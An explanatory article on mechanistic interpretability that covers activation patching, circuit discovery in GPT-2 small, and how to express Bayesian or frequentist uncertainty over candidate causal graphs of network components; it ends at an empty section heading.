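# Reporting uncertainty over causal graphs among neural network components

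## Causal graphs inside a neural network

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow means that one variable influences another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain the behaviour of trained neural networks through their internal parts, usually present a single graph of some parts of a language model and claim that these parts carry out a particular behaviour. Statisticians who infer causal graphs from data in other sciences sometimes publish a probability distribution over several candidate graphs instead. Whether interpretability researchers can do the same depends on what their graph represents and how they arrived at it.

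### The forward pass as a causal model

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A forward pass is one computation from tokens to logits. During the pass, each token position has a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position's stream to another's, and MLP layers, which are small networks that work on each position separately, transform the information at that position. Each head and MLP layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

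A component is any part of the network that an analyst treats as one variable, and its activation is its value in a given run. An arrow runs from one component to another when the second reads the first's output. The layers run in a fixed order, so no arrow leads back to an earlier component and the arrows form a directed acyclic graph. Arrows can skip layers because whatever an early head adds to the residual stream remains available to all later components.

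The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network into nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several options in use, from whole attention heads and MLP layers down to single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. With the nodes they chose, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of the graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives about 81,000 edges for the open model Pythia-410m but only about 10,000 for the larger Pythia-1b, which has fewer layers and heads.

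A structural causal model treats each node in a graph as a variable and gives it a function, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces this kind of modelling to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Most applications add a random error term to each function to represent unmeasured causes. A neural network doesn't need these terms because its input determines every activation, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a deterministic version.

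Geiger and colleagues define Y as a parent of X if there is some setting of all the other variables, and some pair of values for Y, such that switching Y from one value to the other changes X. Nearly every arrow in the GPT-2 graph should meet this definition, because a later component reads a sum to which every earlier one has contributed. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network. In a circuit study, researchers try to find which of those thousands of arrows matter for one behaviour.

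Observing a variable differs from intervening on it. Two heads in the same layer may both respond when a name appears twice. Their activations are then correlated across prompts, so an observer who sees that the first is active can predict that the second is too. But the repeated name drives both heads, and neither influences the other. An intervention sets a variable regardless of its parents' values. In the causal model, it replaces that variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Setting the first head's activation to zero therefore has no effect on the second head. In standard notation, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. Economists and neuroscientists can seldom intervene this cleanly, but an experimenter with access to a network can read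 and set any activation exactly.

### One patching experiment

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a small grammatical task in *Interpretability in the Wild* that has since become a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one.

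Patching replaces a component's activation during a run with its value from another run. To test whether a particular head matters for choosing Mary, the experimenter runs the model three times. The clean run uses the sentence above, and the experimenter stores the head's activation. The corrupted run uses the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right continuation is now "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the head's activation with the stored one and lets everything downstream recompute. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes this procedure in detail.

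*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives measured values for a similar sentence ("When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"). The first two rows below use those values, and the third uses an invented value to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Second name in the sentence | Head's activation comes from | Logit of Mary minus logit of John |
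|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | this run | 3.337 |
| Corrupted | Mary | this run | −3.202 |
| Patched | Mary | the clean run | −1.240 (invented) |

The patch moved the logit difference by −1.240 − (−3.202) = 1.962. The corrupted and clean runs differ by 6.539, so the normalised effect is 1.962 / 6.539 = 0.30. Patching this one activation therefore moves the model 30% of the way back to its original answer. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

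The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences should end in a name, so a head that helps the model predict a name, whichever name it is, will show no effect here, however much the model depends on it.

Patching can also run the other way, with a corrupted activation inserted into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Suppose a component works only if A and B both supply it with correct signals. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks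 it, so only the second experiment shows that A matters.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average over some set of prompts, or to its value on another prompt (resample ablation, which amounts to patching in the corrupting direction). Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. They suggest that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual average as a constant. They therefore used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes information about who the indirect object is but keeps the grammar.

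### Total and direct effects

Overwriting a head's activation and recomputing everything after it measures the head's total effect on the output through all routes. The direct effect is the change along the single edge between two components, with the other routes held fixed. If head A directly adds 2 to the logit difference and also causes head B to add another 3, then A's total effect is 5 and its direct effect is 2.

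Path patching isolates the direct effect by sending the altered activation to only one receiving component, while all the others receive the original. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) had large positive direct effects on the logit difference. These heads attend to the indirect object and copy its name, so the researchers called them name mover heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, reduced the logit difference. One step further back, the researchers found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 act through the name movers by shifting the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

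Ordinary patching would not have separated these roles. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it cannot distinguish between two arrangements. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or dampens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct edge from A to the output.

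Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are chosen as nodes. In the graph of Wang and colleagues, the nodes are attention heads, so a route from a head through an MLP layer to the logits counts as direct. If the MLP layers were also nodes, part of the head's influence in the same network would count as indirect.

### From edge scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. To get one, the experimenter repeats the patching measurement for every edge over many prompts and decides which edges to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of an edge e on one pair of prompts as

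S(e) = (output measure with e patched to its corrupted value) − (output measure in the clean run).

An edge's score for a whole dataset is normally the mean of these values, and a selection rule then turns the mean scores into a graph. The simplest rule keeps every edge whose absolute score exceeds a threshold and deletes the rest.

Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge per prompt, by Méloux and colleagues' count, which comes to 32 million passes for 32,000 edges and 500 prompts. Many studies therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which loses some accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models above 160 million parameters, circuits from one gradient method recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a method that tests edges by actually patching them recovered 79–99%.

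That second method is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it temporarily removes one incoming edge at a time by giving that edge its corrupted value, then computes how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output distribution and the full model's. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. Each test takes place in a graph that has already lost some edges, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of their cases. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had also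 found by hand.

Nothing in the network determines the threshold τ. If τ is 0.010, an edge that scores 0.011 appears in the published diagram and one that scores 0.009 does not, and readers cannot tell from the diagram that the scores were close. Zhang and Nanda used a similar cutoff when they patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task. They averaged the effects over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With the name swap described above and the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three name movers.

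### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In interpretability, circuit faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads. With every other head ablated, its mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full model's value.

Causal faithfulness, a concept from the statistics of causal graphs, is the assumption that causally connected variables in the system under study are also statistically dependent, so no effects cancel exactly. Suppose head A raises a score by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through head B. The score then doesn't change when A does, and a researcher who looked only for a dependence between the two would wrongly conclude that A has no influence on the score. Partial cancellation occurs in GPT-2 small, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 offset some of the name movers'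 effect.

A circuit that left out both A and B would reproduce the score perfectly, so its circuit faithfulness would be complete even though the system violates causal faithfulness. The diagram would lack all the arrows just described.

### One graph or several

Méloux and colleagues argue that circuits should come with estimates of uncertainty, partly because repeated analyses of the same model give different circuits. Doing this fully would mean replacing the single circuit diagram with a list of possible graphs and their probabilities. Suppose a paper reported three graphs for one of the heads that steer the name movers, with a probability of 0.6 that the head affects the output only through the name movers, 0.3 that it also has a direct edge to the output, and 0.1 that it has only the direct edge. The probability of a direct edge would then be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Bayes' rule gives a way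 to compute such probabilities from data and prior assumptions. But anyone can inspect the weights of GPT-2 small, and its forward pass involves no chance. What, then, would the 0.6 be a probability of?

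## Deciding what the probabilities are about

There is a good argument that a probability over graphs makes no sense here, because there seems to be nothing to be uncertain about. Nothing in GPT-2 small is hidden or random, and a script can generate as many prompts as the experimenter wants. Geiger and colleagues argue that experimenters can therefore test claims about a network's structure more strictly than claims about weather, brains or economies.

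If an edge means only that one component feeds into another, there is almost nothing to be uncertain about. Nearly all of the 32,000 edges exist, so a posterior would put almost all its probability on one dense graph, and readers would learn nothing new from it. The 0.6 in the earlier example has to be about something else that the weights determine but nobody has worked out, such as whether a head's direct effect on the output is large enough to matter for a given kind of sentence. People can be uncertain about such facts even though the network is deterministic. The trillionth prime number is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed it can sensibly give a probability of about one in four that it ends in 3.

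Measuring one edge on one prompt takes little compute, but finding a small circuit is much harder. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether a better search method could avoid testing every set. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the simple kind of network found inside a transformer's MLP layers, and assumed that the searcher knows every weight. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on even a single input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and under the approximation schemes they considered. Counting such circuits is also intractable, so a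 researcher who has found one can't easily learn how many others exist. The same researchers argued in 2024, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, that being able to observe and perturb everything does not make circuits feasible to find.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. So in practice, researchers know the full network but remain uncertain about its simplified descriptions.

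### Where the uncertainty comes from

At least six different things can make an analyst unsure of a circuit, and collecting more prompts fully removes only one of them.

| Source | Do more prompts remove it? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism differs between inputs | No, they only measure the variation better | Nothing, since this is a fact about the model |
| The sample of prompts is finite | Yes, for one fixed distribution of prompts | Less variable measurements would help |
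| Edge scores are approximate | Only the random part of the error | Exact patching |
| Analysts choose different settings | No | Justifying one setting, or reporting results across several |
| Several graphs fit equally well | No | Other interventions, if any can separate the graphs |
| Training runs produce different networks | No | Analysing more trained networks |

Méloux and colleagues measured the first source by computing exact patching scores for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half the mean score. Because the scores were exact, this spread reflects how the model's behaviour differs across pairs of prompts and their corrupted versions.

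The same spread makes small samples unreliable. Suppose an edge has a true mean score of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.0055, and the analyst keeps edges that score above 0.010. The standard error of the measured mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 30 prompts it is 0.0010, and the edge will fall below the threshold in about one analysis in six. With 500 prompts it is 0.00025, and the edge will almost never fall below the threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in different examples of the same concept can change a circuit substantially. Searching makes this worse, because the candidates that score best in a sample do so partly by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when analysts scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go.

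More prompts help only if they come from the distribution that the claim is about. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and changed how often particular tokens appeared in the inputs. The resulting circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation. An analyst with a million prompts from one generator may therefore have a precise answer that doesn't hold for prompts from another.

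Approximate scores can be biased as well as noisy. Edge attribution patching estimates an edge's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Méloux and colleagues found that its scores generally had a lower mean than the exact effects and a standard deviation that often exceeded that mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise but does not remove the bias.

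Some settings affect how well the analyst answers a question, while others change the question. The pruning threshold is in the first group when the analyst has no reason to prefer one value to another. *CIRCUS* (2026) treats the resulting disagreement as uncertainty and scores each edge by the share of configurations in which it survives. The corrupted input is in the second group. Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the pass), and they point out that changing the amount of noise changes the question. Weak noise shows which components transmit small disturbances and strong noise shows which transmit large ones, so averaging the two results doesn't answer either question.

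When several graphs predict the same results for every permitted experiment, the data can't favour one over another. A Bayesian analysis will then leave their relative probabilities the same as in the prior, however many prompts the analyst adds.

Variation between training runs matters for a claim that models of this type solve the task in a certain way, because the claim is about a population of networks and GPT-2 small is a sample of one. It does not matter for a claim about only the released GPT-2 small, which is a single set of weights.

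### Choosing the target

An analyst needs to say what would make a circuit the right one before attaching a probability to "the circuit". Researchers use at least three criteria, and a probability means something different under each.

The simplest is the average effect of an edge over a distribution of prompts. With S(e) again the score of edge e on one pair of prompts, the target is

m(e) = E[S(e)],

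where the average runs over all such pairs in the distribution and not only those in the sample. Every edge has such a number, and enough exact measurements will pin it down. The uncertainty takes the form of a range for m(e), or a probability that it exceeds some stated size. An average can hide a lot, though. An edge that raises the output score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has m(e) = 0.

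Many circuit papers aim instead at the sparse subgraph that best reproduces the behaviour. To define it, the analyst has to say which prompts count, how close the match must be and what "sparse" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several versions of sparseness:

- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single element breaks the match. If one component adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2, a circuit containing both can pass this test, because removing either one shifts the score.
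- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of elements breaks the match. The circuit just described fails, because removing both components together changes nothing.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest elements of any that match. If a model has one sufficient route through two components and another through a single component, the longer route can be subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal.

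Adolfi and colleagues add a weaker standard, quasi-minimality. The analyst has to identify only one component whose removal breaks the circuit, and other components may be unnecessary. For a single input, an algorithm can find such a circuit in polynomial time. They suggest that ACDC, the edge-removal method described earlier, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to solve the harder versions of the problem in general. If they are right, a probability attached to ACDC's output shouldn't be read as the probability that the circuit is the smallest one.

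The third target is a simplified graph whose nodes are steps in an algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z without error. One of their candidate graphs has a node P that holds X + Y, and an output that adds Z to P. They searched for a part of the network's activations that plays the role of P.

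The test is a form of patching called an interchange intervention. Suppose the network is processing 2 + 3 + 4, and the experimenter replaces its supposed P with the one from 5 + 1 + 7. If the candidate graph is right, P is now 6 and the network should answer 6 + 4 = 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the candidate graph give the same answer. A probability over such graphs is about which algorithm describes the network, and it depends on which algorithms the analyst included.

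### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, puts these targets into one framework. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, so some brain regions seemed to respond. The paper describes similar results in interpretability, where several methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

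It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks causal questions about it. An analyst defines the task by choosing three things: a distribution μ over the questions, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The risk of an explanation g is its average error,

L(g) = E[D(network's answer to q, g's answer to q)],

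where q is a question drawn from μ. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. For a circuit study, the admissible explanations are subgraphs, each question asks what the output will be after ablating everything outside the subgraph, and D might be the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Once the analyst has fixed the task, the model determines which graph has the lowest risk, so the 0.6 can be the probability that a particular graph has the lowest risk. The framework doesn't specify which task to choose, and an analyst could pick one that favours a preferred graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to state their choice so that readers can see, for example, that only a short list of graphs was considered.

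Which circuits count as correct depends on the questions asked, as the paper's smallest example shows. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose the only question is what the model outputs for each X, and everything outside a circuit is set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} then all have zero risk. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie. Now suppose the questions also cover what happens when an experimenter sets one component to 1. With B set to 1, the real output is always 1, but the circuit {A} still predicts that the output equals X, which is wrong when X is 0. The circuit {B} fails in the same way when the experimenter sets A to 1, so only {A, B} is correct on every question.

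*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- **Estimation error.** The analysis would have come out differently with other prompts, random seeds or settings.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation has a high risk. Probabilities over a list of graphs add up to 1 however bad the graphs are, so a posterior can look decisive when every candidate is poor. The paper therefore asks authors to report the remaining risk of the explanation they select.
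- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk, as {A} and {B} did. The paper recommends reporting the whole equivalence class in such cases.
- **Mismatch between quantity and claim.** The analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another. A classifier may be able to read a concept from a network's activations, for instance, without the network having computed that concept.

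Variation across inputs is acceptable in itself, but it causes misspecification if every admissible graph has to describe all prompts with a single route. If the analyst reports the variation as doubt about the graph, the result is a mismatch.

### A model with two routes

Suppose a model uses route 1, through head A, on 60% of prompts and route 2, through head B, on the other 40%. Corrupting a route lowers the output score by 1 on the prompts that use it and has no effect on the rest. An experimenter patches both routes on 1,000 prompts and finds that 600 used route 1 and 400 used route 2.

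The estimated share for route 1 is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%. With 100,000 prompts the interval would shrink to about 59.7% to 60.3%, but the share would stay near 60%. By contrast, if the experiments can distinguish the candidate graphs, more data will push the probability that each one is correct towards 0 or 1.

There are three candidate graphs: route 1 only, route 2 only, and both. One prompt that clearly uses route 2 rules out "route 1 only" as a description of all prompts. Even if the test misjudged 5% of prompts, a model with only route 1 would appear to use route 2 on about 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the experimenter saw 400. The probability of the graph with both routes is therefore close to 1. Reporting "60% route 1, 40% route 2" as a distribution over graphs would wrongly suggest serious doubt about which graph is correct, when there is almost no doubt.

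The two readings also lead to different predictions. Suppose another model uses the same route on every prompt, and the evidence gives a 0.6 probability that it is route 1. Both models then have a 0.6 chance of using route 1 on the next prompt. The chance of using it on all of the next ten prompts is still 0.6 for the second model, but 0.6^10, or about 0.006, for the first. Someone who cut route 1 to disable a behaviour would expect to stop it on 60% of prompts in the first model, and on either all prompts or none in the second.

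Averaging the effects and then applying a cutoff hides the difference completely. In the two-route model, the mean effects are 0.6 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps route 1 and deletes route 2. Nearly every new sample of 1,000 prompts would give the same result, so route 1 would have an inclusion frequency of almost 100% and route 2 almost 0%. The published graph would be very stable but wrong for 40% of prompts.

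Pîslar and colleagues found something similar in real networks. In the middle layers of their adding model, candidate graphs with partial sums passed some interchange interventions and failed others. They ask whether a graph with 70% accuracy is mostly right or a misleading account of the network, and they respond by assigning different inputs to different graphs. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, individual graphs covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination of graphs covered 75% and another 88%. Like the 60% above, these coverage figures are shares of inputs. The evidence that the model switches between algorithms is weaker than in the invented example, because the method groups inputs by how well each graph fits them, and the inputs in a group need not share any recognisable property. Combining graphs also stopped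 increasing coverage when the researchers required only 80% accuracy, because every graph then covered all the inputs.

When a model mixes routes, each route's share can also depend heavily on the prompts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three mechanisms by which language models recall which items in a text belong together: one uses an item's position in the list, another uses the item it was paired with, and the third points directly to the answer. The experiments used pairs of inputs for which each mechanism would give a different answer after an interchange intervention. The positional mechanism was imprecise for items in the middle of the list, so a test set with longer lists would probably give different shares for the same model.

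### Bayesian and frequentist wording

A Bayesian uses probability to express how strongly the evidence supports a claim, including a claim about something fixed. A Bayesian could write of the two-route model, "Given these 1,000 prompts and a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the model uses route 1 on between 57% and 63% of prompts in this distribution." The Bayesian could add that the graph contains both routes with probability above 0.99.

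A frequentist uses probability to mean how often something happens over repeated sampling. The true share of prompts on which the model uses route 1 is fixed, so the frequentist would write, "We estimate that the model uses route 1 on 60% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%." The 95% describes the method, which produces intervals containing the true share in 95% of repeated samples. The frequentist assigns no probability to either graph, but would say that the data reject both single-route graphs at a stated error rate.

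The two intervals agree here because the sample is large and the prior is weak. Reports about graphs can differ much more, even when they use the same data. In the example with components A and B, if the questions are only about ordinary outputs, a frequentist would report a confidence set containing {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A Bayesian with equal priors would give each of the three a probability of one third, and one with a strong preference for small circuits might give {A} and {B} nearly one half each.

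If an edge appears in 90 of 100 circuits computed from resampled prompts, the 90% is an inclusion frequency over samples. The scores in *CIRCUS* are frequencies over analysis configurations, so they depend on which configurations the analysts tried. Neither frequency is the Bayesian probability that the edge is real, which requires a prior over the candidate graphs and the likelihood of the recorded activations under each graph.

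## Computing a posterior over candidate graphs

Once an analyst has chosen some components, stated what an edge between them means, and recorded their activations over many runs of the model, the data D form a table with one row per run and one column per component. Most methods expect each entry to be a single number. An attention head's output is a vector, so the analyst has to reduce it to a single number, for example by projecting it onto a chosen direction.

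Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a candidate graph G:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) P(G′),

where the sum runs over every candidate graph G′. The prior P(G) is the probability of the graph before anyone looks at the data. The marginal likelihood P(D | G) is the probability that the graph gave to the data that turned up. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1.

Friedman and Koller (2013), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, describe a method from the early 2000s that had gene data in view. Biologists could measure thousands of genes but had only a few hundred experiments, so many graphs explained the data about equally well and picking the best one was arbitrary. A particular edge might still appear in nearly all the good graphs. Its edge inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the graphs that contain it:

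P(edge | D) = Σ P(G | D), over all G containing the edge.

### Averaging over edge strengths

A graph can say that A influences B without saying how strongly. To predict any activations, the analyst also needs the edge strengths and noise levels, written together as θ. Since these are unknown, the marginal likelihood averages over them, weighting each value by its prior probability:

P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) dθ.

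With a single possible edge, the integral has a simple solution. Suppose that if the edge A → B exists, B's activation b equals w times A's activation a, plus noise with variance 1. The prior for w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the edge doesn't exist, b is only noise. The Bayes factor is the marginal likelihood with the edge divided by the marginal likelihood without it, and its natural logarithm is

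log BF = (Σab)² / (2(Σa² + 1/τ²)) − ½ log(1 + τ²Σa²).

The first term grows as A becomes a better predictor of B. The second is a penalty for not knowing the edge's strength, w. A graph with the edge spreads its predictions over many values of w, and most of those values fit the data badly.

If 100 runs give Σa² = 100 and Σab = 32.7, the estimated slope is about 0.33. With τ = 1, the first term is 5.3 and the penalty is 2.3, so the log Bayes factor is 3.0 and the data are about 20 times as probable with the edge as without it. If Σab had been 0, the log Bayes factor would have been −2.3, or about 10 to 1 against the edge. Because of this penalty, *Bayesian Discovery of Linear Acyclic Causal Models* (Hoyer and Hyttinen, 2012) uses a uniform prior on graphs and adds no separate penalty for extra edges.

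The size of the penalty depends on τ. If the analyst had thought much stronger edges plausible and set τ = 10, the same 100 runs would give a log Bayes factor of 0.74. With even prior odds, the probability of the edge would be 0.68 instead of 0.95. A reader therefore needs to know the prior on edge strengths as well as the prior on graphs.

*Bayesian causal discovery* (Lungu, Shaska and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for larger graphs when all effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian with a known, equal variance. Many other models have no such formula. Hoyer and Hyttinen, who allow non-Gaussian noise, use the Laplace approximation. They find the parameter values at which the integrand peaks, measure its curvature there, and replace it with a bell curve of the same height and curvature.

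### The prior on sparsity

In a network with a known layer order, a uniform prior over graphs gives every possible edge a prior probability of one half. For the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small, the expected number of edges is then 16,000, whereas ACDC kept 68 on the task of completing a range of years. An analyst who expected a circuit of about that size could give each edge an independent prior probability of 68/32,000, or about 0.002. The prior odds against each edge would then be about 470 to 1, and an edge would need a log Bayes factor above 6.2 to become more likely than not. The expected size should not come from the data under analysis, because that would count the same evidence twice.

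Friedman and Koller use another prior, in which every number of parents is equally likely and, for a given number, every set of parents is equally likely. If a component has 155 possible parents and a limit of three, the prior probability that it has no parents is 1/4, and the prior probability that one particular component is its only parent is 1/620.

Friedman and Koller note that statisticians usually pay little attention to the prior on graphs, because more data increases the influence of the likelihood but not of the prior. Lungu and colleagues show that it can take many runs for the likelihood to outweigh the prior. In their linear model, the probability of a graph that lacks a real edge falls exponentially with the number of runs, n. But the odds against a graph with one superfluous edge grow no faster than √n, because that edge could always be too weak to detect. With a hundred times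 as many runs, those odds grow only tenfold.

This matters a great deal for sparse circuits, where almost all the possible edges are absent. With 1,000 runs, √n is about 32. If the odds were 32 to 1 against each of nearly 32,000 absent edges, each would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03, and the expected number of false edges would be nearly 1,000. With the prior of 0.002 per edge, it would be about two. These figures are rough because they ignore constants and treat the edges separately. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulations with 380 possible edges and 300 observations, where removing the sparsity prior raised the average number of wrong edges from 69 to 164.

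### Adding patched runs to the likelihood

Consider the graph with edges A → B, A → C and B → C. In an ordinary run, the probability of the three activations is a product with one term per component:

P(a) P(b | a) P(c | a, b).

Now suppose the experimenter patches B. The value b then reveals nothing about B's parents, because the experimenter chose it. B's term drops out and leaves

P(a) P(c | a, b).

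C's term still contains b, because C reads the patched value. Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, call this kind of replacement a perfect intervention. The general likelihood multiplies the terms of all unpatched components over all runs:

P(D | θ, G) = ∏ (runs m) ∏ (components i not patched in m) P(xᵢ in run m | values of i's parents in run m, θ).

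A single calculation can therefore use both ordinary and patched runs. If the experimenter patches B in 200 of 1,000 runs and never patches C, the other 800 runs provide the evidence about B's parents, and all 1,000 provide evidence about C's.

Patching helps to identify a component's parents, even though the layer order already establishes which way each arrow points. If A drives B strongly, their activations rise and fall together, and a graph in which A is the parent of C will fit ordinary runs about as well as one in which B is. Patching B with values from unrelated prompts breaks the link between A and B, so the two graphs predict different activations for C.

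An experimenter can add a fixed vector to a component's activation instead of replacing the activation. The component's parents still influence it, so its term stays in the likelihood with a shifted mean. Han, Vo and Brown (2025) call this a soft intervention in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* and regard it as more realistic for gene experiments.

A forward pass contains no noise, so the noise in all these terms has to represent variation from outside the chosen components, an assumption that needs separate justification.

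### What the layer order saves

Three variables have 25 possible acyclic graphs. Each of the three pairs can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, which gives 3³ = 27 graphs, and two of those are loops. Six variables have 3,781,503 acyclic graphs. Friedman and Koller considered listing every graph feasible only for four or five variables, and Hoyer and Hyttinen managed about six. Some exact methods find edge probabilities without listing the graphs, but *DiBS* (Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit of these methods at about 20 variables.

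Edges in a network only run forwards, so six components have 15 possible edges. Each edge is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible graphs. There are fewer if some of the six are heads in the same layer, because those heads can't influence each other.

The order also makes the choices independent, which saves much more work. If the order is unknown, making A a parent of B rules out making B a parent of A, so the analyst has to consider the whole graph at once. If the order is known, no combination of choices can create a loop. Suppose the prior on graphs is also modular, meaning that it is a product with one factor per component, and each factor depends only on that component's parents. Suppose too that each component's edge strengths have their own independent prior. Friedman and Koller show that the posterior then splits into a separate choice of parents for each component:

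P(parents of i are U | D) = ρᵢ(U) sᵢ(U) / Σ ρᵢ(U′) sᵢ(U′).

Here sᵢ(U) is the marginal likelihood of component i's activations given the parent set U, ρᵢ(U) is the prior factor, and the sum runs over all parent sets allowed for i. The posterior probability of a graph is the product of its components' parent-set probabilities. The inclusion probability of an edge from j to i is the sum of the probabilities of i's parent sets that contain j. For six components, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 scores determine the probabilities of all 32,768 graphs.

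GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so its last MLP layer has 155 predecessors and 2¹⁵⁵ possible parent sets, or about 5 × 10⁴⁶. With a limit of three parents, the number is

1 + 155 + 11,935 + 608,685 = 620,776.

The 156 components have about 21 million candidate parent sets in total. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, scoring each set requires a regression with at most three predictors. Ordinary hardware can therefore compute an exact posterior over graphs of all the heads and MLP layers, if the analyst accepts the linear model and the limit on parents.

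That limit is hard to defend for a language model. Friedman and Koller call it fairly innocuous because few of their applications need large parent sets. But Wang and colleagues found four heads in GPT-2 small that act through the name movers. If a single name mover takes input from all four, a limit of three parents rules out the right graph. A limit of four would allow it, but the last MLP layer alone would then have nearly 24 million possible parent sets.

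### A posterior for three components

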